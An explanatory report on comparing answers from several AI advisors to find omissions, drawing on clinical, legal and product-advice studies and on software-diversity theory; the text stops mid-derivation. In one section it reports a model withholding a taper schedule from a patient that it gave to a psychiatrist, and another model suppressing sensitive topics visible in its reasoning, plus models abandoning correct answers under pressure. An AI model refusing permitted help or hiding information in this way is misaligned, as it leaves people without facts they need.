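# Comparing independent AI advisors to find what one of them left out

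## What an AI advisor can leave out, and why its answer does not show it

Comparing independent AI advisors is a way to check advice for gaps. A person puts the same question to several AI models, or to one model under several sets of instructions, and looks for facts, risks and options that appear in some answers but not others. The method targets omissions, which are hard to find by reading a single answer, however carefully, because the reader sees only what was included.

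Suppose a woman living in Chicago on a green card, which makes her a permanent resident of the United States, is offered a three-year post in Lisbon. She tells a chatbot about her situation, including the green card, and asks whether to accept. The chatbot compares the salary with Lisbon rents, covers schools and health insurance, and suggests negotiating a moving allowance. Everything it says could be true, yet it doesn't mention that a permanent resident who spends years outside the United States can lose that status, or that a re-entry permit would give her some protection only if she applies for it before she leaves. That information might decide whether she takes the job.

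In this report, an advisor is an AI model, or one model under one set of instructions, that answers a person's question about what to do or believe. A consideration is a fact, risk, option or argument that bears on the decision. An omission is a consideration that should have affected the decision but is missing from the answer.

### Omissions, falsehoods, slant and brevity

A reader can find a false statement in the text and look it up, but anyone who grades advice only for falsehood will pass the Lisbon answer. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) therefore scored AI answers to 60 clinical scenarios on two scales, from 0 to 3 for harm from what an answer contains and from 0 to 4 for harm from what it leaves out. All six models scored worse for omission. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and Gringras wrote the scenarios to make caution and helpfulness conflict, so the result shows what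 a test for falsehood alone can miss, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Slanted wording is a different problem from omission. If the answer had included a line about "some paperwork for your residency", it would have mentioned the consideration, but too weakly to be useful. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the notes that AI software drafts from conversations between doctors and patients. They had to grade each missing fact by how much of it survived elsewhere in the note: nothing, a fragment, or a full restatement.

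Leaving things out can also be good editing. Everything relevant to a move to Portugal would fill a book, and a warning on page 90 would help her no more than no warning at all. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise clinical note may acceptably leave out facts that came up in the consultation. So the number of facts missing from an answer doesn't by itself show that the answer is faulty.

An answer that leaves something out can look just like a complete one. Language models struggle to spot omissions even when they have the full record. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models do poorly at finding what someone has cut from a document, and much better when placeholders mark the gaps. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by one planted error and had AI judges score both notes against the transcript. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed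 note from the correct one when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact, on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

Rewording the judge's instructions did not fix this. It helped to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of the two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Human experts may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians who reviewed such notes caught omissions about as often as plain errors, presumably because a physician knows what to expect in a note. The woman in Chicago has no transcript to check against and lacks a physician's knowledge of what to expect.

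### Missing by what standard?

Identifying an omission requires a standard for what the answer should contain. One such standard is a list of actions rated by experts. For the medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. An answer contains an omission if it fails to recommend an action the physicians rated appropriate, and by this definition omissions make up more than 80% of severe errors. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses a looser standard. Its instructions to an AI checker define an omission as information that "medical literature would recommend including" and whose absence may harm the patient, and they require the checker to report even the smallest omission.

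Lists are useful because someone writes them before seeing the answer, but they are only as reliable as the rule used to make them. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, but that comparison also used different graders and items. Gringras found a similar disagreement, in which one AI grader found a harmful omission in 551 answers, but a second, using a different rubric, scored 477 of them as having none.

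The person who got the advice could also judge an omission, by saying a year later whether she had wanted to know what was left out. This respects that the decision is hers, but her judgment comes too late to help, and she can't make it if she never finds out what she missed. It also depends on how much she understands. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked four attorneys to review chatbot conversations about legal trouble. One attorney noted that the chatbots had not asked car-accident victims about neurological injuries, and that laypeople "just focus on broken bones". A client who does this might well report that the advice was excellent.

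The standard closest to the purpose of advice is whether the omitted point would change the decision. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) wrote two lists for each of 30 requests for advice. The first list covers what a well-tailored answer should use or ask about. The second, shorter list covers what they call decision-flip claims, the facts that could make the recommendation unsafe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, spare time and fitness belong on the first list, and a heart condition belongs on the second.

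But this standard misses real omissions if it is read too narrowly. The woman might still take the job but file for the permit first, so "the decision" has to include how and when she acts as well as whether she does. Several small points may also change the decision together when none would alone. No one can directly observe what a person would have decided with one more fact, so researchers mostly rely on expert lists, and the omission rates they report depend on what those lists include.

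### Four causes

A model can omit a point because it lacks the knowledge, fails to recall it, drops the point when selecting what to include, or withholds it on purpose. The answer looks the same in all four cases.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it most of what it can draw on. Post-training then uses demonstrations, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers, including what it tends to put in and leave out.

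The simplest cause of an omission is ignorance. A rule may be too recent or too obscure for the pretraining text to cover. In Escher and colleagues' sample, attorneys considered some of the legal advice poor even though it described the law correctly, because it didn't account for how risky dealing with the legal system had recently become. That omission could come from ignorance of recent events, though a transcript can't prove it.

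The missing knowledge may also be about the person. If she had never mentioned her green card, a good advisor would have asked about her immigration status. Litvak and Liu found that five models raised about two relevant unknowns per answer without added guidance. A checklist of six areas of a person's life, such as health, deadlines and dependents, increased this to between 3.5 and 5.8. When given stored facts about the user, every model raised fewer unknowns than it did with no personal information. The profiles were synthetic and another AI model did the scoring, but the pattern held across all five models.

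A model can also leave out something it has in some sense learned. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a candidate answer was correct. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. These models are small by current standards and each question has a single correct answer, usually a name, so the percentages won't transfer to advice about jobs. But there too, asking the same model many times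 may never bring up something it has in some sense learned.

### Coverage and selection in product advice

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, split a model's task in two to separate the options it never considers from those it considers but does not choose. They took requests posted on Reddit in 2019 for help choosing a car, a laptop or headphones, and recorded the products that other users named in reply. Coverage is the share of requests for which the model's own list of candidates includes at least one of those products. Selection is how often the model picks one of them when its list includes one.

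For each request, the researchers asked Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, three times to list 20 plausible products. They merged the lists, kept the first 40 names and had the model choose from them.

| Product | Requests | Coverage | Selection, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 171 | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Laptops | 176 | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Headphones | 49 | 57.1% | 39.3% |

For laptops, the community's product was nearly always on the list, but the model did not choose it more than half the time. For headphones, the product was often missing from the list. Someone who saw only the final recommendation could not tell which had happened.

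A model may leave a product off its list because it has little information about the product, or because it has the information but gives the product's name too low a probability to write it. Hallak and colleagues have some evidence for the second reason. In 28 of 69 car requests where a community product was absent from the list, the text of the request had made that product's name more probable, but not enough for it to appear.

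A further experiment tested whether models stand by their first advice. For each of 150 car requests, the researchers fixed one community alternative in advance and collected three recommendations from each of six models. When a recommendation differed from the alternative, they showed both names to the same model in a fresh conversation, in both orders, without indicating which was its own. The models chose the alternative in both orders in 1.9% to 6.5% of eligible cases. For laptops, two leading models did so in about 10% to 11%.

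Those rates are low, and they don't mean that the first advice was wrong. No human judged the products, a mention on Reddit doesn't prove quality, and comparing two names is a different task from proposing one. Still, in those cases the model chose an option that its original answer had not recommended. An alternative picked without regard to quality is also easy to reject, so the rates are poor evidence of how often a model would switch to the best option it had left out.

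### Points withheld on purpose

In one IatroBench case, Claude Opus 4.6 withheld advice it was able to give. A patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly, and no doctor who will prescribe more. The patient asks how to taper off. In all five graded answers, the model declined to give a schedule, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to find a prescriber. When the same case was presented as a psychiatrist's question, all five answers contained a schedule.

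It is less certain how general this is. Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omission than answers to doctors on the 0-to-4 scale, but Opus did that grading. Opus gave its own answers a gap of 0.65, while an independent AI grader put Opus's gap at 0.06. The paired questions differed in wording and in what they asked for, as well as in who was asking.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can sometimes see a point there that the final answer omits. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics in early 2025. For 72 of them, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the final answer contained none. Training or a filter between the reasoning and the answer could produce this pattern.

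An AI advisor can leave something out without scheming, because it was trained to be cautious or because its maker set a rule about certain subjects. A model that withholds information to steer the person's choice is a harder case.

### The argument for a panel

The woman in Chicago can't tell which of these things happened to her answer, and the right fix depends on which it was. If the model knew the point but didn't mention it, asking in other words may bring it up. If the model never learned it, rewording won't help, and if one company's training suppresses it, she needs a model from another company. A panel, meaning the set of advisors she asks the same question, is attractive because she can use it without knowing why the point was left out. Models do vary in what they mention. Among the 23 that Escher and colleagues tested, the share of answers that pointed the user to a lawyer or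 another outside source of legal help ranged from 38.8% to 96.0%.

The case for relying on a panel has four premises:

1. The advisors' omissions are sufficiently independent: when one advisor misses a point, the others are not much more likely to miss it too.
2. Some advisor on the panel mentions the missing point.
3. The comparison picks that point out from everything else on which the answers differ.
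4. The reader recognises that the point matters and uses it.

If all four premises hold, she takes the green card into account when she decides. Independence makes the second premise likely but doesn't guarantee it. A panel can also succeed by luck, since one mention of the re-entry permit is enough, whatever led the other advisors to omit it. Independence matters most when all five answers agree and none mentions the permit. She then has to decide whether their agreement is a reason to think nothing is missing. If the advisors tend to miss the same things, she has learned little from the four extra answers that she didn't learn from the first.

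## How comparing answers reveals an omission

Suppose the woman in Chicago puts her question about Lisbon to three advisors, A, B and C. She gives each the same facts: the salary, the green card, and her hope of becoming a US citizen in a few years. Comparing their answers takes six steps:

1. Ask each advisor separately, so that none sees another's answer.
2. Split each answer into single considerations.
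3. Match the considerations that mean the same thing in different words.
4. Make a table with a row for each consideration and a column for each advisor.
5. Examine the rows that only some of the advisors fill.
6. Ask each silent advisor whether it judged the point immaterial, did not think of it, or disputes it.

She can do this by hand with three short answers, and software can do much of it for longer ones. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models answer research questions independently. A fourth model then listed which claims came from which answer, and sorted the points into those where the answers agreed or added to each other and those in dispute.

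### Keeping the answers separate

The first step matters because models tend to move towards answers they see. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often twelve models went along with a group's answer on nine tasks. The six models that were most reliable on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch measured in people in 1951. But each model tended to conform more on tasks that were hard for the other models. If advice works the same way, an advisor is most likely to copy on hard questions, where the person asking most needs a separate answer.

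Research on human groups is more closely related to omissions than those experiments, which are about changing an answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which each member of a group held some facts that the others lacked. The groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone had, and they found the right solution less often than groups whose members all had the full information. If A, B and C discussed Lisbon before answering, they might well settle on rents.

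### A table for three advisors

Here is what the three answers contain, with one extra row at the bottom.

| Consideration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon rents | A third of her pay | Half of her pay | A third of her pay |
| Health insurance in Portugal | Yes | Silent | Yes |
| A long absence can cost her the green card, and she must apply for a re-entry permit before leaving | Silent | Yes | Silent |
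| Rules for bringing a pet | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| A compulsory Portuguese exam within 90 days of arrival | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| A year or more abroad usually interrupts the residence she needs for US citizenship | Silent | Silent | Silent |

She most needs B's point about the green card. C's point about pets is true but irrelevant, since she has no pet. The exam A mentions doesn't exist. The last row matters because she might prefer to become a citizen first and move later, and the re-entry permit wouldn't solve that problem. But she would never see this row, because a table built from the three answers would have only the first five. The sixth is included only for this example.

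The first row is a contradiction. A and B give different figures for rents, so they can't both be right, and she can settle the matter by looking at listings. The green card row is a coverage difference. B says she could lose her status, while A and C neither mention this nor deny it, so she would miss the omission if she looked only for contradictions.

Let *M* be the set of considerations that ought to affect her decision, and *U* the set of everything that at least one advisor mentions. Comparing the answers can reveal an advisor's omission only if the missing point is in both *M* and *U*. It cannot reveal a point in *M* that every advisor left out, because that point is not in *U*. *U* may also contain padding or inventions, which are not in *M*.

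In the example, *M* contains rents, insurance, the green card and citizenship. A omits the last two, and B mentions one of them, so the detection rate for A's omissions is 50%. She can't calculate this rate herself, because she doesn't know what is in *M*.

### How finely to match

The table depends on what she counts as the same point. If she labels one row "immigration", it will include both B's warning about the green card and A's imaginary exam. Only C will then appear to have left something out, although A also omitted the green card warning. She could also make the opposite mistake by splitting health insurance into "private cover" and "cover until she can join the public system". If A wrote one phrase and C the other, the table will appear to have two gaps even though both advisors made much the same point.

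Researchers who automate claim checking encounter both problems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one unit, then accepted all of it based on evidence for only part of it. Splitting claims more finely doesn't always help. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that how a system splits claims affects the results, but no method improves them consistently across text lengths and checkers.

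*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable procedure. A model extracted the main argument and supporting points from essays on public debates, then labelled each pair of arguments as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. To test the labels, two of the researchers sorted 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 with four labels and 0.80 when they merged these into two, "substantially overlapping" or not. So people can agree fairly well on whether two arguments are roughly the same, but less well on how close they are.

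There may be no single correct way to match points across answers. The same difficulty arises when several experts list faults in software, because someone has to decide which descriptions refer to the same fault. *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2008) points out that this decision affects how much the experts appear to overlap, yet had received little attention. In another study, Hornbæk treats matching as a way to make sense of the problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists.

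A sensible level of detail is one row for each action the advice calls for. "File a form before leaving" and "consider becoming a citizen first" both concern immigration but call for different actions, so they belong in separate rows. The two phrases about health insurance lead to the same action, so they can share a row.

### Why a majority vote is the wrong rule

Keeping only what most of the advisors mention can discard something important. In the Lisbon table, this rule would keep rents and insurance and drop the pet and the exam, but it would also drop the green card. A vote makes sense when every voter answers the same question, but A and C gave no opinion on whether the green card matters, so a vote would count their silence as a "no".

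Usability testing shows how much a majority rule can discard. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems found, all four evaluators noticed only 20%, and 46% were noticed by only one evaluator each. Relying on the best evaluator alone can also miss problems. *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* notes that some of the hardest problems to find are found by people who otherwise find few.

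Some of those lone findings may not have been real problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using 150 errors known in advance. In one comparison of two AI reviewers, one found 56 of the errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85. A rule that required both to agree would have discarded 50 real errors. (These figures count only correct findings, so they don't show how many false ones a reader would have had to sift.)

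*KWBench* (2026) is closer to advice, because it tests whether models recognise a problem in professional work without being prompted to look for it. On 44 tasks, exactly one of the eight best models passed, and each of the eight was the only one to pass at least two of them. Here too, the weaker models sometimes recognised problems that the strongest one missed, although passing a whole task differs from mentioning one point.

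Points that most advisors agree on can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) warns that models may agree because they share a bias or a memorised shortcut. But if the woman kept every point that any advisor mentioned, she would study for an exam that doesn't exist. She therefore has to check each point that only one advisor raised.

### False alarms and shared omissions

A false alarm is a coverage difference that doesn't correspond to an omission. It comes from padding, when one advisor adds a true point that has no bearing on the decision, or from invention, when the point is false. Padding mostly wastes time. If five advisors each add two unneeded points, she has ten to check and may give up before she reaches the point about the green card. An invention can do more damage, because it might lead her to turn down a good job.

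*Rubricon* (2026) includes a test for padding in its instructions for a model that lists what an answer is missing. The model takes each item off the list and checks whether the answer still deals correctly with the user's question. If it does, and the item only concerns something the user never raised, the item doesn't count as missing. The test removes the pet and keeps the green card, which she mentioned. It doesn't remove the exam, because a compulsory exam would matter if it existed, so she has to check separately whether it does.

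The test is also too strict for some advice, because it excludes warnings about conditions that the user gave no sign of having. Litvak and Liu's marathon runner may not mention a heart condition because he doesn't realise it matters, and a question about his heart would then fail the test. Someone who uses the test to shorten the list should make an exception for dangers serious enough to ask about anyway.

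The other failure is a shared omission, such as the citizenship rule in the last row. She spends no time on it, because it produces no row for her to examine. She could check everything in the table, correct the rent figure, apply for the permit and still leave at the wrong time. How often this happens depends on how independent the advisors' omissions are.

### Asking the silent advisors

Once B has raised the green card, she can ask A and C about it by name. Responding to that question is easier for a model than raising the point unprompted. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged single words or listed every word that fitted. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which penalises wrong inclusions as well as omissions and equals 1 for a perfect result.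 Across models of increasing size in one family, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

Those models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap on this kind of task almost disappeared. But the right answer in that task followed a short rule, which isn't true of what matters in a move abroad. When Chen and colleagues had models review finished lists, the models spotted planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. So asking A "Does a three-year absence put her green card at risk?" will probably work better than asking "Did you leave anything out?"

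The replies could help her classify the points in the table that only one advisor raised. A might agree that the green card matters and say it hadn't considered that. A and B might call the pet rules irrelevant, since she mentioned no pet. B and C might dispute the point about the exam, in which case the advisors contradict each other and she can check a government website to settle it.

In practice, if she writes "another expert says you missed this", A may agree whether or not the point is good. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after a user objected. It would be safer to ask about the green card, the pet and the exam together, in neutral words, without saying where they came from. If an advisor accepts all three as important, she learns very little from its answer.

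She should also be cautious about an advisor's explanation for leaving the point out. If it says "I didn't think of it", it wrote that only after she asked, and she has no record of how it produced the first answer to check the claim against. An advisor that withheld the point on purpose could give the same reply. A specific reason is more useful. If C replies that the absence wouldn't matter because she could fly back every summer, she can check whether the law works that way.

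### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Researchers have long used disagreement between models to measure how uncertain they should be about an answer. These methods can look like the comparison described here, but they don't measure missing content.

An early example is *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which trains several simple learners on the same labelled examples. The method then searches for a new input that half the learners classify as positive and half as negative, and a teacher supplies the correct label. Asking about such an input is informative because either label rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. In the paper's simplest case, the learner must locate a hidden number between 0 and 1. It gains less and less information from questions at random points, but a question that halves the remaining interval always yields one bit.

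Every learner on such a committee must answer yes or no to every input, so none can omit an answer. The inputs also come from outside the committee. In the Lisbon case, the equivalent would be asking all three advisors whether the green card is at risk, which she could do only if she already knew to ask.

Semantic entropy applies a similar idea to free text. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled several answers to one question from one model. They grouped answers that implied each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over different meanings. High entropy suggests that the model is making the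 answer up.

Grouping can fail in the same way as matching. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Long answers show most clearly why the method can't find omissions. When Farquhar and colleagues had the model write a sentence of a biography again, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. This variation made it harder to check the original biography, so they split that biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. The method never tests a fact missing from the original biography, because it never leads to a question. The variation they discarded would have been useful for finding omissions.

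*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) measures how much more similar a model's answers are, on average, to each other than to other models' answers. If the average similarity is 0.9 among the model's own answers and 0.5 with the other models' answers, the score is the difference, 0.4. This catches a model that confidently repeats the same mistake, which sampling from that model alone would miss. The paper reports that the score is most informative for questions with one correct answer.

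A request for advice rarely has one correct answer. Two good answers about Lisbon could look dissimilar because they emphasise different things, and the score wouldn't show which point was missing from which answer. If both left out the citizenship rule, that omission wouldn't raise the score.

### Does disagreement reflect missing knowledge?

Even for questions with a correct answer, it isn't safe to assume that models disagree because one of them lacks some knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, July 2026), a workshop paper, tested a consequence of that assumption. If several questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model should get them all wrong without it and tend to get them right with it, so across many models, the answers to those questions should be right or wrong together.

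Ali recorded each answer as right or wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of questions. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix grows when many questions are correlated with one another. Chance alone can raise it to about (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of times a model answers the whole set.

He began with repeated answers from a single model. Its knowledge doesn't change between attempts, so any link between the questions must come from the way the experiment is run. In 12 runs with independent random draws, no link appeared. For Llama-3-8B, with 173 questions and 100 attempts, the largest eigenvalue was 4.97, below the limit of 5.36.

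Links did appear when all the questions in one attempt shared a random seed, the number that determines the random part of a model's word choices. With Qwen2.5-7B, the eigenvalue was 10.00, above the limit of 2.69. A random draw that favoured the letter B on one multiple-choice question also favoured it on the others. Using the same worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. In one model, this happened because the model copied the letters of the example answers.

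Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Differences in overall skill explained the largest pattern. To find the source of the second largest, he moved the answer options to different letters. If the pattern came from missing knowledge, it should have stayed with the questions, but it mostly followed the letters. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements, the remaining pattern was borderline statistically significant and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

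Models may still have knowledge gaps in common, since the test often misses a small group of related questions. With nine linked questions, it detected the link in at most a quarter of simulations. The models were also small by current standards, and the study scored answers to set questions, so it didn't test what models mention without being asked. Disagreement between models can still be useful. Agreement with two larger models was a better guide to Qwen2.5-7B's errors than 100 of its own samples.

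The result does count against attributing a difference between advisors to what each one knows. A may have missed the green card by chance, so she can't infer from the omission that A knows less about immigration.

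## Independence and the chance that all advisors miss the same point

The chance of a shared omission, such as the citizenship rule in the Lisbon example, depends on how many points each advisor misses and on how far they miss the same ones. The detection rate measures how well the rest of the panel makes up for one advisor's omissions. For advisor A it is

detection rate = 1 − P(all the others omit a point | A omits it)

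where the bar means "given that". The probability on the right is the share of A's omissions that nobody else on the panel mentions.

### Two advisors

Suppose A and B each miss 40% of the points that ought to affect a decision. If their omissions are independent, B misses 40% of the points A missed, just as it misses 40% of everything else. B mentions the rest of A's omissions, so the detection rate is 60%. Both advisors miss the same 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all the points.

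Now suppose their omissions are correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the omissions are independent and 1 if A and B miss exactly the same points. When each advisor misses a share *m* of the points, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both advisors miss a point is 0.16 + 0.12 = 28%. B therefore misses 0.28 / 0.40 = 70% of A's omissions and reveals only 30%. If their misses were independent, B would reveal 60%, with no change in either advisor's miss rate. For two advisors with the same miss rate, the detection rate equals (1 − *m*)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 always halves it.

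B is still worth asking, because A alone covers 60% of the points and the pair covers 72%. But someone who assumed the two were independent would expect 84%, and the error grows with the size of the panel. Five independent advisors that each miss 40% of the points would all miss the same point only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so a person who assumed independence could stop looking too early, after five answers.

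### Easy points and hard points

Models that learned from the same text may well have the same gaps. But omissions can be dependent even when the advisors have nothing in common, because some points are harder to think of than others.

Suppose half the considerations are easy, like Lisbon rents, and half are hard, like the citizenship rule. Each advisor has a 10% chance of missing an easy one and a 70% chance of missing a hard one, so each still misses 40% overall. A and B work completely separately, so for any particular point, A missing it doesn't make B more likely to miss it.

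Out of 100 considerations, A misses 5 easy ones and 35 hard ones. B misses 10% of those 5 and 70% of those 35, so both advisors miss 25 considerations, compared with 16 if their omissions were independent. B reveals only 15 of A's 40 omissions, a detection rate of 37.5%. The rate is so low because most of what A missed is hard, and B also tends to miss hard considerations.

This result comes from research on software. Engineers who need a very reliable system sometimes use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. This used to be expensive, but language models now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions again.

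The method works best if different versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that would happen. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is

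(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example above, θ is 0.1 or 0.7, always 0.3 away from the mean of 0.4, so the variance is 0.09 and the total is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The variance is zero only when every input is equally difficult, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

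They illustrated this with two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, both land tails 26% of the time, more than the 25% expected from independent coins, even though neither coin affects the other. The excess is small because the two conditions differ so little.

A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two separately written programs both fail on 0.37%. So when one program fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time. Nearly all the inputs in the example are easy, and the failures occur on the few hard ones. Littlewood and colleagues explain that one program's failure is therefore evidence that the input was hard.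 Similarly, the few points that one excellent advisor omits may be the same ones that another omits.

The same reasoning applies to searching for faults in a single program, which is more like looking for gaps in advice. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* reports that treating repeated uses of one fault-finding technique as independent always gives overly optimistic results.

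Better advisors can have a lower detection rate. Suppose A and B stop missing easy points but do no better on the hard ones, so each misses 35% of the points instead of 40%. The share that both miss falls only from 25% to 24.5%, so the detection rate drops from 37.5% to 30%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

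Adding an advisor to a panel can never increase the number of points that all of them miss, because only one advisor needs to mention a point. Majority voting is different. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions of a program can make the vote worse if there are inputs on which more than half the programmers would fail. In the easy-and-hard example, five advisors all miss 8.4% of the points, which is well below the 25% for two advisors but about eight times what independence would predict.

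### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests.

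Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed.

Some pairs did much worse than others, and the detection rate for a pair can depend on which program's failures the comparison is meant to find. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so comparing the two would have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, and the Virginia program was right on 613 of those, so the same comparison would have revealed 65% of the Irvine program's failures.

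One of the shared faults was an omission. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already been used and corrected in an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

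The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to conclude that N-version programming doesn't work. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs from this experiment, with majority voting, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs.

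The tenfold excess of joint failures can't carry over to advisors that often miss things. If two advisors each miss 40% of the points, the share they both miss can't exceed 40%, which is only 2.5 times the 16% expected under independence. But working separately doesn't guarantee independent omissions for these advisors either.

### Advisors that find different points hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input that is hard for one programmer is hard for all of them. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both versions fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and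 negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Negative covariance between two advisors' misses is better than independence. Suppose A misses 10% of legal points and 70% of financial ones, B does the reverse, and there are equally many of each. Each misses 40% overall, but if their misses are independent within each category, they miss only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the points in common. The detection rate, which is the share of A's misses that B catches, is then 82.5%. So B could be a poor advisor on its own and still be the best one to pair with A.

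Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but someone still has to find methods that differ in the right way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed faults behind such joint failures and thought that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce them. Larger differences may help more. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) studied 36,123 programs written to the same specification and found that pairing two versions was more effective when they were in different programming languages.

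### Estimating what neither advisor mentioned

The woman can't use these models to find out how many points her own advisors missed. She can try to estimate that from the overlap between their answers, using a method biologists developed for counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then catches some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) applies the method to any search by two people for the same set of items, such as the relevant papers for a review.

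Let A mention *a* of the points that matter and B mention *b* of them, with *c* points on both lists. Let *N* be the unknown total. If B's points are a fair sample of the total, A should have mentioned about the same share of them as of all *N* points:

*c* / *b* ≈ *a* / *N*, so *N* ≈ *ab* / *c*

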